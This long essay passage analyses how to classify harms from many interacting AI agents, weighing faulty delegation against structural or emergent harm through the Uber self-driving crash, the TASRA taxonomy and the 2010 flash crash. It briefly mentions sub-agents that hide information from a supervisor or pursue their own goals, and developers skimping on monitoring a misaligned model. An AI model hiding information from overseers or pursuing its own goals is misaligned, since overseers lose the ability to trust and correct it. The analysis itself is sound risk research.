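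In the economics of delegation, the difference between what a principal wants and what the principal gets is called agency loss. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) gives the example of a mine owner who can't see how hard a miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find, rather than a $500 one, from one third to two thirds. With a fixed wage, the miner has no reason to work hard, and the owner expects $1,000. The owner can reduce the loss by offering a $100 bonus for a $2,000 find. The miner then works hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

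Rauba and colleagues apply this to a supervisor agent whose sub-agents may hide information or pursue goals of their own. On the booking server there is no agency loss to reduce, because every agent already does what is best for its principal. To call that faulty delegation, one has to say that a delegation can serve its principal perfectly and still be faulty because it harms other people.

Kolt criticises "single-single" alignment, in which one agent faithfully serves one person, for ignoring the costs to everyone else. For example, an agent running an online shop might buy products that do egregious damage to the environment. Kolt wants agents to promote a wider range of interests, and wants policymakers to deal with collusion and other distortions that arise when agents interact. But Kolt thinks agency law and theory are unlikely to deal fully with the wider effects of delegating so much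 to agents. Kolt's argument therefore supports a broad understanding of what a principal owes to others, but not the claim that better delegation would be enough.

### Where the International AI Safety Report puts them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, sorts risks into three groups, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It puts interactions between agents under malfunctions, in the part on reliability. According to the report, systems of several agents bring new kinds of reliability failure when the agents coordinate poorly or conflict. For example, when a lead agent divides a literature review among several specialised agents, one agent's error can spread to the others. The report puts correlated failures in the same group.

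They place emergent harm outside their third group, systemic risks, though that group might seem the more natural place for it. They define systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the two they discuss are disruption of the labour market and threats to human autonomy. They treat over-reliance on AI decision-makers partly under autonomy, so emergent harm and much structural harm end up in different groups.

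This placement is closer to the faulty delegation view than to a fourth category, since the people who build and run a system are supposed to prevent malfunctions. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) makes a similar choice. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes "multi-agent stability" among the principles for testing and deployment.

Neither placement settles the question. The literature review has one operator, who could fix it. The experts' term "conflict between agents" also covers agents that work for different people, but they don't say whose malfunction such a conflict would be. They say liability is harder to assign when several agents are involved, because it may be unclear when and how the failure happened. In work published before December 2025, they found little evidence of such failures in deployed systems.

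### Would one principal's precaution have worked?

Courts already have a test for whether someone was at fault for a harm they didn't intend. In English law, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a loss that was sufficiently foreseeable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on how English law applies to new technology, concluded in a legal statement that English law can largely deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026).

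Negligence matters more in England than Ayres and Balkin's comparison of AI with employees suggests. As Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, an AI system has no legal personality there, so nobody is liable for its conduct the way an employer is liable for an employee's. Outside contract and product liability, a victim must usually show that a person was careless.

Foreseeability is hard to establish at first. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt, and its user can't foresee them all. But foreseeability should become easier to establish as the dangers become known. After nine jams at a planning office, a tenth shouldn't surprise anyone. Some scholars would also let courts ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable, rather than the particular incident. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that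 this approach helps establish a duty of care, but says it doesn't show how to divide fault among several parties.

A precaution that would have worked is harder to find. Asking whether one principal could have prevented the harm by taking a reasonable step is the single-actor test, applied only to principals.

| Case | Could the principal foresee the harm? | Would the principal's own precaution have worked? |
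|---|---|---|
| A retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents fight over orders | Yes, because the retailer set both targets | Yes, a common target or a joint trial before release |
| A firm's misconfigured price monitor floods another company's service | Yes | Yes, a cap on requests |
| An agent two steps down a chain books the wrong hotel | Yes, as a general type of error | Yes, a confirmation step before payment |
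| A resident's agent is one of ten thousand that comment on a road | More so as such jams become known | No, because it would have saved the staff ten minutes out of ten months |

Where one organisation runs all the agents, the case for counting the harm as faulty delegation is very strong. The retailer could have tested its agents together, and it is hard for it to claim surprise after Reid and colleagues' warnings about conflicting targets. Giving the harm its own category would not make it any clearer.

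The argument is harder to make when thousands of strangers are involved, because if any one resident had stayed silent, the office would still have had 9,999 comments to read. English courts can partly get around this problem by sometimes holding a person liable for a material contribution to the damage, as Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) notes. But a judge would also have to find that sending one accurate comment was careless, which seems unlikely.

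Contracts don't help much either, because the residents have none with one another. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that if no contract provides for harm to outsiders, their only possible remedy is in the common law. The Taskforce left open how contracts would interact with negligence and other common-law rules when several agents are involved.

Sometimes a party other than the agents' principals could have acted alone to limit the harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers platforms on which AI agents interact with thousands of others and pick up strategies from them. It may be impossible to trace the resulting harm to any one principal's choices. But the platform's operator chose to allow unrestricted, unmoderated interaction, and a court can ask whether that was reasonable. The victim then has someone to sue, but the harm still isn't faulty delegation, because the operator's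 fault lies in how it ran the platform, and it never delegated anything to those agents.

### A duty on every principal

Supporters of the faulty delegation view can reply that negligence is the wrong test for a crowd, because it means judging one person's precaution with everyone else's conduct held fixed. A duty on all principals would change everyone's conduct at once. For example, every agent could be required to check whether someone had already made its resident's point about the road and, if so, to add the resident's name to that comment. If the ten thousand comments made only 200 distinct points, the staff would need about 33 hours to process them instead of 1,670.

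The duty would also make fault easy to identify. A resident whose agent ignored the rule would have delegated carelessly, whether or not that one comment made a difference, just as a driver can break the speed limit without causing a crash. Tomašev and colleagues propose something similar for competitive markets, where agents can win business by skipping expensive safety checks. Their "safety floors" would make verification compulsory for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions.

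One reply is that somebody has to set the common rule. The planning office would have to create the list that residents add their names to, and decide when two comments make the same point. In other cases, the right limit for each agent depends on how many other agents there are, which a single principal usually doesn't know.

The theory has the same gap. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) proves, for a model in which learning agents impose costs on one another, that well-chosen payments can recover the group's welfare. The "principal" who makes these payments is whoever designs incentives for the whole group, not the person behind one agent. Tomašev and colleagues likewise leave enforcement of the safety floors to governance.

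The planning office jam therefore counts as faulty delegation if there was a rule and residents ignored it. If there was no rule, no resident's instructions could have made a noticeable difference. The faulty delegation view doesn't cover the failure to make a rule, unless it also counts the people who failed to make it as bad delegators.

The worry that a separate category would excuse everyone is still reasonable, but insisting that some principal must have been at fault could lead to unfair blame. Tomašev and colleagues warn against the "moral crumple zone", in which people are placed in a process where they have no real control so that they can take the blame when it fails. A resident whose agent sent one accurate comment could be put in that position.

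## The case that structure is a feature of every harm

Blaming a careless principal doesn't explain why the principal was careless. A company may cut its safety checks because its rivals have cut theirs, and a criminal may take up scamming because AI has made it cheap. On a third view, incentives and conditions like these underlie malicious use, faulty delegation and self-originated goals. Structure is then part of how harms come about rather than a fourth kind of harm, much as poverty contributes to many diseases but isn't itself a disease.

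Zwetsloot and Dafoe had already presented structure as a perspective. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) defended that view in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, after noticing that people were using the term "structural risk" for several different ideas.

### Why the category has vague edges

Clarke and Whittlestone define structural causes as incentives that make people, even competent and well-meaning ones, more likely to cause harm. Such incentives contribute to very different harms. For example, researchers who want recognition publish a language model, and somebody else uses it to mass-produce misinformation. Engineers disable a safety mechanism to improve their product's performance. Companies and states gradually hand control to AI systems to stay competitive.

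They argue that it therefore makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They would instead ask how important structural causes are for a particular risk, or how much changing incentives would reduce that risk compared with other measures. Someone could still define structural risks as those with especially important structural causes, but they warn that this category would have vague boundaries.

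In a comment under the post, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger objected to one of their examples, the 2018 Uber crash, which they had said could also count as an accident. Krueger found it hard to believe that the engineers hadn't realised they were making the car less safe. Clarke largely agreed, and by then thought that talking about structure mostly added confusing abstraction. Clarke wrote that when things go wrong, the cause can be malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often a "complicated mixture of all three". One could call a harm structural if it came mostly from incentives, but what "mostly" means is unclear.

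Krueger replied with a scale of culpability from law:

- intent
- oblique intent (a known side effect)
- recklessness (a known chance of one)
- negligence (a chance the person should have known about)
- accident (nobody could have expected the person to know)

The scale grades what one person knew and wanted, so it doesn't help to measure the part that incentives played.

### The Uber crash

On 18 March 2018 a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. (Clarke and Whittlestone mistakenly write that a passenger died.) The US National Transportation Safety Board gives the official account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

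Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when braking could only soften a crash, and to rely on the human operator instead. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. MIT Technology Review reported at the time that emergency braking would have started about 1.3 seconds before impact, and that the preliminary findings did not establish whether this would have been enough.

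The evidence that competition led the engineers to limit the braking is mixed. In 2018 Business Insider spoke to seven current and former employees of Uber's self-driving unit and read internal emails. The unit was well behind its rivals. A product document from November 2017 set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later several engineers wrote that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. But they gave safety as the reason, because a sudden manoeuvre is dangerous if the operator doesn't take over and other drivers aren't paying attention. One employee noted that gentler responses might also make the ride smoother. The evidence for competitive pressure as the motive is therefore mainly the timing and what employees said afterwards.

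Other decisions show the pressure more clearly. Fortune (2019) reported that less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, while other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two. Employees told Business Insider that the change let Uber log more miles without hiring more drivers. Uber later admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". The industry treated miles driven without human help as a sign of progress, which could make an operator reluctant to take the wheel.

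| What contributed to the crash | Who could have changed it | What may have encouraged it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator was looking at her phone | The operator | Working alone, and the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works |
| One operator per car | Uber's managers | The wish to log more miles with the same staff |
| Limits on emergency braking | Uber's engineers | Pressure for a smooth ride, and worry about startling other drivers |
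| Poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators | The unit's leaders | Bonuses for reaching milestones quickly |
| Little state oversight of testing | Arizona's transport department | A lack of federal safety standards for such systems |

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It attributed Uber's contributing failures to an inadequate safety culture. The crash counts as faulty delegation in the three-way sort, because Uber supervised both its car and its operator badly. But some pressure, or a gap in the rules, also contributed to nearly every failure, as Clarke and Whittlestone would expect.

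The crash also shows why "mostly" is hard to define. An attentive operator, a second operator or a working brake might each have saved Herzberg. If several changes would each have prevented the harm, there is no way to divide the harm among them into shares that add up to 100%.

Supporters of a fourth category answer that, under the single-actor test, it doesn't matter how much the incentives contributed, so the Uber crash stays out of the category and the flood of comments at the planning office goes in. Vague edges, a serious problem for a category defined by its causes, are therefore much less of a problem for one defined by this test.

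Research on older disasters supports the broader claim that structure contributes to accidents. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on safety science to argue that risk depends on how a system is built and organised, and that the best defence is to remove the danger through design. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI developers with the organisations behind three technological disasters, and argues that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards failure without negligence or malice. Because this argument relies on historical parallels, it shows how AI companies could fail but not how likely they are to.

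### What the labels are for

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) argued that the large majority of existential risk from AI (the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe) is structural, like climate change. Krueger expects companies to deploy AI recklessly because they wouldn't bear all of the harm themselves. Krueger objects that calling the result an accident excuses people who should have known better, while calling it misuse implies that they wanted it. Krueger wrote that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal gain.

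The replies on the forum LessWrong were partly about the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with painfully obvious risks that nobody had mitigated, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote Google DeepMind's list of four risk areas, thought the word assigns blame in discussions of products. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents, for example, and still blame Boeing. Shah thought "structural", by contrast, suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

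Krueger accepted that this was a good point about rhetoric, but replied that blaming developers leads people to think more careful developers would solve the whole problem, even though incentives will keep pushing developers to be less careful. Both wanted companies to answer for the harm, but they disagreed about which word would let companies avoid responsibility.

Others wanted the labels for different purposes. Steven Byrnes found that newcomers often assume an AI catastrophe must be something a person wanted, even after repeated explanations, so he thought a term for the unwanted kind was useful in teaching. Rob Bensinger would classify cases by how they unfold. He would count a would-be dictator losing control of an AI system as an accident, because the dictator's wishes no longer affect the outcome. A commenter called zeshen wanted labels that show which measures would help, and used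 guns as a comparison. Better safety protocols could help when someone mistakes a real gun for a prop, while school shootings call for laws and security, and wars for better international relations. Krueger thought this approach might be useful in very limited contexts, but that AI is too unlike guns for the comparison to hold.

Byrnes ended up agreeing that accident and misuse don't cover everything, and gave an example. Two countries at war each tell a powerful AI system to help them win. Both systems comply, and between them they kill everyone. Byrnes wouldn't call this an accident, because the systems did what their designers intended, and wouldn't necessarily call it misuse either. The case resembles the booking server. Byrnes thought such cases were rare enough to set aside most of the time, but they are hard to reconcile with the view that structure is only ever a feature of some other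 kind of harm.

### A decision tree that covers every case

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) aims to classify every societal-scale harm from AI. Its method comes from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers start from the failure they want to prevent and divide its possible causes by a series of tests. If the answers to each test cover every possibility, the final categories do too. The tree in *TASRA* sorts harms by accountability, meaning whose actions led to the harm, whether those people formed a unified group, and whether they acted deliberately.

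| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the AI technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility | Fully automated companies trade with one another until they use up the land and water that people need |
| Did the creators expect a major impact on society? | Type 2: bigger than expected | Artificial hate speech that a company made to test its filters leaks online |
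| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: worse than expected | An email assistant learns that anxious users accept more of its suggestions |
| Did they intend to harm anyone? | Type 4: wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system that creates problems for its users, although staff complain |
| Are they acting for a state? | Type 5: criminal weaponisation | Criminals convert delivery drones to carry explosives |

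A yes leads to the next question, and a yes to the last one leads to Type 6, state weaponisation.

Every question in the tree after the first is about the creators, and all but the last of these are about what they expected or wanted. Those questions have an answer only if the creators form a group with shared expectations. If fifty companies build systems with different aims and the systems together cause a harm, there may be no common intention. So the first question has to be whether such a group exists, and the tree needs a category for cases where it doesn't. Critch and Russell call Type 1 a hedge in case the other types don't cover everything. They criticise an earlier taxonomy for assuming that an AI system's creators have a single intention, and they put the 2010 flash crash in Type 1.

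The three-way classification of agent harms has the same gap, since each of its categories requires a particular fault. This counts against the third view, because even if incentives contribute to every harm, some harms can involve none of those faults. Clarke and Whittlestone themselves write that some risks, including the gradual handover of control and the weakening of nuclear deterrence, could occur without malintent or incompetence.

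The cases that don't fit may be common. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from published documents, records whether a human or an AI system caused each risk and whether it was intentional. The coders marked 20% of the risks as "Other" for cause and 30% for intent. These percentages don't measure structural harm, because some documents may have been vague about causes.

Critch and Russell's tree also has a weakness with crowds of agents. Its first question is about who created the technology, and it mentions the agents' users only in the description of Type 1. *TASRA* gives the example of a bot that persuades someone to take a lunch break in Central Park. One copy does no harm, but a million copies persuading a million people at once would badly overcrowd the park. *TASRA* puts this example under Type 2, where a single team made the technology. By the same reasoning,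 the planning office's flood of comments would be Type 2 if all the residents used one company's agent and Type 1 if they used agents from a hundred companies, though the residents would have done the same thing in both cases.

Whether a group is unified is also a matter of degree. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how accountability can disappear inside one organisation when several teams and levels share it, as well as along chains of agents that start other agents. An engineer told Business Insider that one team at Uber might not know that another had disabled a feature. Supporters of the third view can fairly say that diffusion of responsibility has vague boundaries too.

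Covering every case doesn't make a classification useful. Critch and Russell point out that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would also be exhaustive. They think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful measures, and Type 1 does suggest measures. When the combined activity of many agents causes harm, they call for new norms for all of the agents and for institutions that can notice interactions no single company could.

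### Interaction as a sub-group

The auditing firm Eticas instead makes agentic AI one of the 10 categories in its risk taxonomy, which also has 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026, *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*). The first sub-group under agentic AI covers what an agent does with its tools. The second, "multi-agent integrity", covers emergent behaviour, poor coordination, conflicting objectives and failures that spread from agent to agent.

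The main rule is that each subcategory should need one test procedure. Eticas splits a risk that needs two methods and merges two risks that auditors would always test together. Galdon Clavell and colleagues also keep risks separate from their causes, so they treat unrepresentative training data as a cause of discrimination, not as a risk itself. Competitive pressure would presumably count as a cause too, which is close to the third view. But they have a category for governance failures, such as unclear responsibilities, because they regard these as the main reason for real incidents.

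A sub-group suits an auditor because an audit starts from a particular system. Eticas could test a retailer's inventory and cash-flow agents together and grade the result. It couldn't do this for the residents' agents, which have ten thousand separate owners and don't form a system that anyone could submit for an audit. Over-reliance on AI belongs to another category, still in development, so the scheme separates emergent harm from the gradual handover of decisions, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say that no single taxonomy serves all uses.

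### The cost of each choice

If every harm is structural, the label doesn't help anyone decide what to do. "Commercial pressure" would have been a reasonable explanation of Herzberg's death, but nobody could have acted on it. The NTSB instead made recommendations to particular bodies. It asked Arizona to require companies to submit an application, including a plan for inattentive operators, before testing, and to have experts review the applications. It asked the federal road safety agency to make its voluntary safety reports compulsory, and Uber to finish setting up its safety management system. Uber had already brought back the second operator and made Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. Those changes made Uber's cars safer, but the Arizona rules would also have applied to Uber's competitors.

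A separate category has the opposite drawback, because people may stop looking for structural causes in the other three. Employees told Business Insider that colleagues blamed everything on the operator. Anyone who classified the crash as faulty delegation and treated incentives as a separate category could easily have stopped at the operator too. Shah and colleagues give structural risks their own area and then concentrate on misuse and misalignment. But competition can worsen those as well, because a developer in a race may spend less on protecting its models from theft or on monitoring a misaligned model.

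Clarke and Whittlestone ask how much a change in incentives would reduce a given risk compared with other measures, and that question can be asked of a harm in any category. Many other measures were available in the case of the Uber crash, such as having a second person in the car, but one resident could take hardly any in the case of the planning office.

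## Was anyone's delegation at fault? The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in under five minutes. It regained almost all of them over the next fifteen minutes, and no news explained either move. Critch and Russell class this flash crash as a harm for which no single group is accountable, but US authorities have at different times pointed to one company's trading instructions and to one man's fraud.

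People had written the trading programs' rules in advance, so the programs were not AI agents in today's sense. But each one traded for a principal without anyone approving individual orders, and the exchange kept a record of every trade. The crash is therefore a good test of whether a harm involving many agents can be explained by somebody's bad delegation.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The crash started in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and was then worth about $55,000. The staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published a report on the day's events in September 2010. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes that report at length and adds an analysis of E-mini trades by more than 15,000 trading accounts. The report and the paper are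 not fully independent, since the regulators drew on an early version of the paper and several of its authors had worked for the CFTC.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 2:32 | Prices swing unusually widely, and there are fewer and fewer orders to trade against |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, other short-term traders and longer-term investors buy the contracts |
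| 2:41 to 2:45 | High-frequency traders sell about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and the price drops steeply |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts and end up with only about 200 more than before |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, under 1% of the level at the start of the day, and the exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
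| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and it soon starts to rise |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In the share market, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities take place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is back near its earlier price, and so are most shares |

After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled the trades that were 60% or more off. They included trades in the consulting firm Accenture, whose shares fell from $39.98 to one cent and recovered to $39.51 within about four minutes.

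High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very often and try to hold very little. Kirilenko and colleagues counted the 16 most active accounts of this kind as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, or about 6,000 with slower short-term traders included. The mutual fund company's program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. At that rate, if nobody else had bought, the two groups together would have reached 6,000 contracts in little more than two minutes.

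Many of the other traders who bought were arbitrageurs, who profit from small price differences between markets. They bought E-minis and at the same time sold shares, or funds that track the S&P 500, which spread the fall from the futures market to the share market.

### The instruction to sell

The seller was the fund company Waddell & Reed, which held a large portfolio of shares. To hedge, it sold futures so that a gain on them would offset a loss on the shares. Its program aimed to sell futures equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time.

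That is a reasonable rule when heavy trading means there are many willing buyers. On 6 May much of the volume was the same contracts changing hands among high-frequency traders. Suppose 30,000 contracts trade in one minute, and the program sells 2,700 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 60,000, the program sells 5,400, although no new buyer has appeared. The rule therefore sped up the selling just as the market became less able to absorb it.

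The best evidence that the delegation was at fault is that Waddell & Reed had handled a similar sale differently before. According to the regulators' report, the company had made another sale of at least this size in the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell then, compared with about twenty minutes on 6 May.

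The company and the exchange both disputed it. According to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, Waddell & Reed said it believed it was one of 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off and that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily. In a reply quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), CME, which runs the E-mini market, called the orders legitimate and consistent with market practice. It pointed out that they made up 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program was running.

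Both had an interest in saying so, and the percentages are less reassuring than they look. Volume counts a contract again each time someone resells it, but the pressure on the price depends on how much sellers want to sell compared with how much others are willing to hold. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that between 2:32 and the pause, longer-term sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than longer-term buyers bought. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in that time, slightly more than the whole excess. On a rough calculation that holds everyone else's trading fixed, there would have been no excess without the program.

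Under the single-actor test, the answer is probably yes. If Waddell & Reed had set a minimum price or spread the sale over the afternoon, the steep fall would probably not have happened that day. A strong supporter of the faulty delegation view could conclude from this alone that the delegation was at fault.

However, the instruction was dangerous only because of the state of the market. On a calm day, as the company said, the same program might have finished unnoticed. Changing the instruction would also have left the market just as vulnerable to the next large seller on a volatile afternoon. US government bonds had a flash event on 15 October 2014, and no comparable sell program caused it.

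### Sarao's cancelled orders

Almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with spoofing, or placing orders that one intends to cancel. An exchange shows traders its order book, the list of outstanding offers to buy and sell. A large block of sell orders makes it look as if many people want to sell, and other traders may lower their prices. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the sell orders. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao* describes how Sarao used an automated program and other techniques to do this and the reverse.

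On 6 May Sarao's program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total. According to the CFTC (2016), the program modified its orders over 81,000 times that day, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth between $170 million and over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all the sell orders in the book. In its original complaint, the CFTC (2015) alleged that they contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash.

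Sarao's orders did make the order book more lopsided, as their share of it shows. Critics attacked the next step in the allegation, that this imbalance moved the price. Whether it had much effect is harder to say, because the orders were some way from the current price, where they were unlikely to result in trades.

Terrence Hendershott, a finance professor, stated for the CFTC that Nav Sarao's program had contributed to the imbalance and to the conditions that regulators blamed for the crash, according to FindKnowDo's *CFTC Publishes Appendix to Motion against Nav Sarao*. Craig Pirrong, another finance professor, replied that Hendershott's own estimates of the program's effect on prices were minuscule compared with what the CFTC claimed, the Center for Financial Stability reported. According to FindKnowDo's *Finance Professor Calls CFTC Allegations That Nav Sarao Caused Flash Crash "Outrageous"*,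 Pirrong also argued that the price rose about as much when Sarao switched the program off as it had fallen when he switched it on. That pattern would make prices fluctuate but wouldn't drive them steadily down.

The timing helps Pirrong's case. Sarao's program cancelled its orders at 2:40, a minute or two before the steep fall began. If cancelling such orders usually lifted the price, they can hardly have been pushing it down at 2:42. Someone could still argue that hours of false selling pressure had already scared off buyers.

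The most detailed study of this question is another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016). They had order book data to the millisecond, while Kirilenko and colleagues had only completed trades. They found the imbalance that Sarao's orders would have produced, but imbalances that far from the current price had almost no relationship to later price movements. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that the sell program and the nervous market were together enough to explain it. They concede that nobody can rule out after the fact that some programs were watching for such imbalances and withdrew because of them.

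Ten months later, in a proposed settlement, Sarao admitted the allegations in the complaint, including manipulation on at least 12 days, one of them 6 May, and agreed to sanctions of more than $38 million, according to the CFTC (2016). He also pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and admitted making at least $12.8 million illegally over about five years. His admissions establish that he manipulated the market on the day of the crash. They are much weaker evidence that he helped cause it, because a defendant who settles accepts the regulator's wording and no court weighed Hendershott's estimates against those of his critics.

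Sarao admitted attempting to manipulate the E-mini tens of thousands of times, and the market didn't collapse on the other days he tried. Spoofing alone was therefore not enough to cause the crash. Without him, the sell program would still have met a market with too few buyers. On the evidence so far, the answer to the single-actor test is probably no.

The crash also doesn't fit well under malicious use. Sarao intended to shift prices slightly and profit from the difference. He apparently didn't want a collapse, and Aldrich and colleagues argue that neither he nor anyone else in the market could have foreseen that his trading would cause one. The fraud was malicious use on any definition, but the crash was at most a side effect of it.

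### Programs that did their job

On the day the regulators published their report, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". On this reading, the harm emerged from programs that each did what its owner wanted. The sell program sold its 9%, the arbitrageurs kept two markets in line, and the high-frequency traders kept their holdings small.

Kirilenko and colleagues tested the last of these. They measured, second by second, how high-frequency traders' holdings changed as the price moved during the three days before the crash. The pattern did not differ significantly while the price was collapsing. The slower short-term traders, whom they call market makers, did change their behaviour, and some who had traded earlier in the week didn't trade at all on the day of the crash.

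So the fastest programs traded as they normally did, without malfunctioning, but that included selling into a fall. In the three days before the crash, they accounted for about 34% of the selling by traders who accepted an existing buyer's price, and about 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before the price moved down a step. The pattern was similar on 6 May, and they often used up the last buy orders at a given price.

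The same behaviour can do more damage than usual when buyers are scarce. Kirilenko and colleagues note that they measured how holdings and prices moved together but did not show that one caused the other. They also could not see orders that never led to a trade, so they could not tell how many offers to buy the fast programs withdrew.

The single-actor test has a third result here. If one of the 16 high-frequency traders had not traded that day, the other 15 would have gone on passing contracts among themselves. None of the 16 could have prevented the crash alone by behaving differently.

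| Reading | The change in one actor | Would the crash have happened anyway? | Would the market still have been fragile? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty delegation | Waddell & Reed sets a minimum price or sells more slowly | Probably not | Yes |
| Malicious use | Sarao doesn't trade | Probably | Yes |
| Emergent harm | One high-frequency trader stays out | Almost certainly | Yes |

The first and third readings are compatible. The crash required both a careless order and a market full of programs whose ordinary reactions made a fall in prices worse. Legal cases tend to focus on the careless order because someone can be held accountable for it, while a regulator who wants to prevent another crash has more reason to look at the reactions.

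### When the number of programs decides the outcome

A simple model shows how reactions can turn a small fall into a large one without any program being badly designed. Suppose that a program responds to every price fall of 1 by selling enough to push the price down by a further 0.3. It then responds to that 0.3 with another 0.09, and so on. An initial fall of 1 becomes

1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.027 + … = 1/(1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43.

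The responses of several identical programs add up. After a fall of 1, three of them together push the price down by a further 0.9, and the total fall is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. With four, each fall is 1.2 times the size of the one before, and the price keeps falling.

| Programs | Size of each round compared with the last | Total fall after ten rounds of selling | Eventual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
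| 2 | 0.6 | 2.49 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 6.86 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 32.15 | No limit |

Each program is the same from the first row to the last. A firm that tested its program alone would find that it made a fall 43% larger, which might seem acceptable. The test would give the same result however many copies other firms were running.

The model also shows why the single-actor test can be unstable. With four programs, any one owner could stop the runaway by switching off, because three programs produce a large but limited fall. With five, each round is 1.5 times the last, and it would still be 1.2 times the last if one owner switched off, so no single owner could stop it. The harm is the same in kind in both cases, and an owner who doesn't know how many others there are can't tell which case they are in.

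The model leaves out two things that limit how far prices fall in real markets. A low enough price attracts buyers, and a program that holds only a few thousand contracts soon has nothing left to sell, so prices eventually stopped falling in the flash crash. But Aldrich and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a more realistic simulation, in which the probability of a flash crash depends on the ratio of high-frequency traders who use up other people's orders to slower traders who care about what the shares are worth.

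### Halting the market

The five-second pause probably ended the fall in the E-mini. CME's system triggers a pause when a chain of automatic sell orders would otherwise push the price more than 6 index points at once. During the pause, traders can place and cancel orders but cannot trade, and the market reopens with an auction. In the model's terms, a pause interrupts the rounds, so buyers have time to arrive before the next one.

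Aldrich and colleagues suggest a rival explanation, which they call preliminary. Reports of trades in a large fund tracking the S&P 500 arrived later and later as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports started to be marked as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled back because they couldn't trust the data and returned once they could trust it again. Aldrich and colleagues also say that the pause may have been needed before the data could be corrected.

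The share market had nothing as quick. It did have market-wide halts, which dated from the crash of 1987, but the Dow had to fall by 10% to set one off, and on 6 May it stopped just short of that. Regulators made two changes:

- **Limits for single shares.** Since 2013, trades in a share have to take place within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For the largest companies the band is normally 5% either way. If the price stays stuck at the edge for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. This replaced a simpler pause that regulators had brought in within weeks of the crash.
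- **Earlier market-wide halts.** A fall of 7% in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% does so again, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

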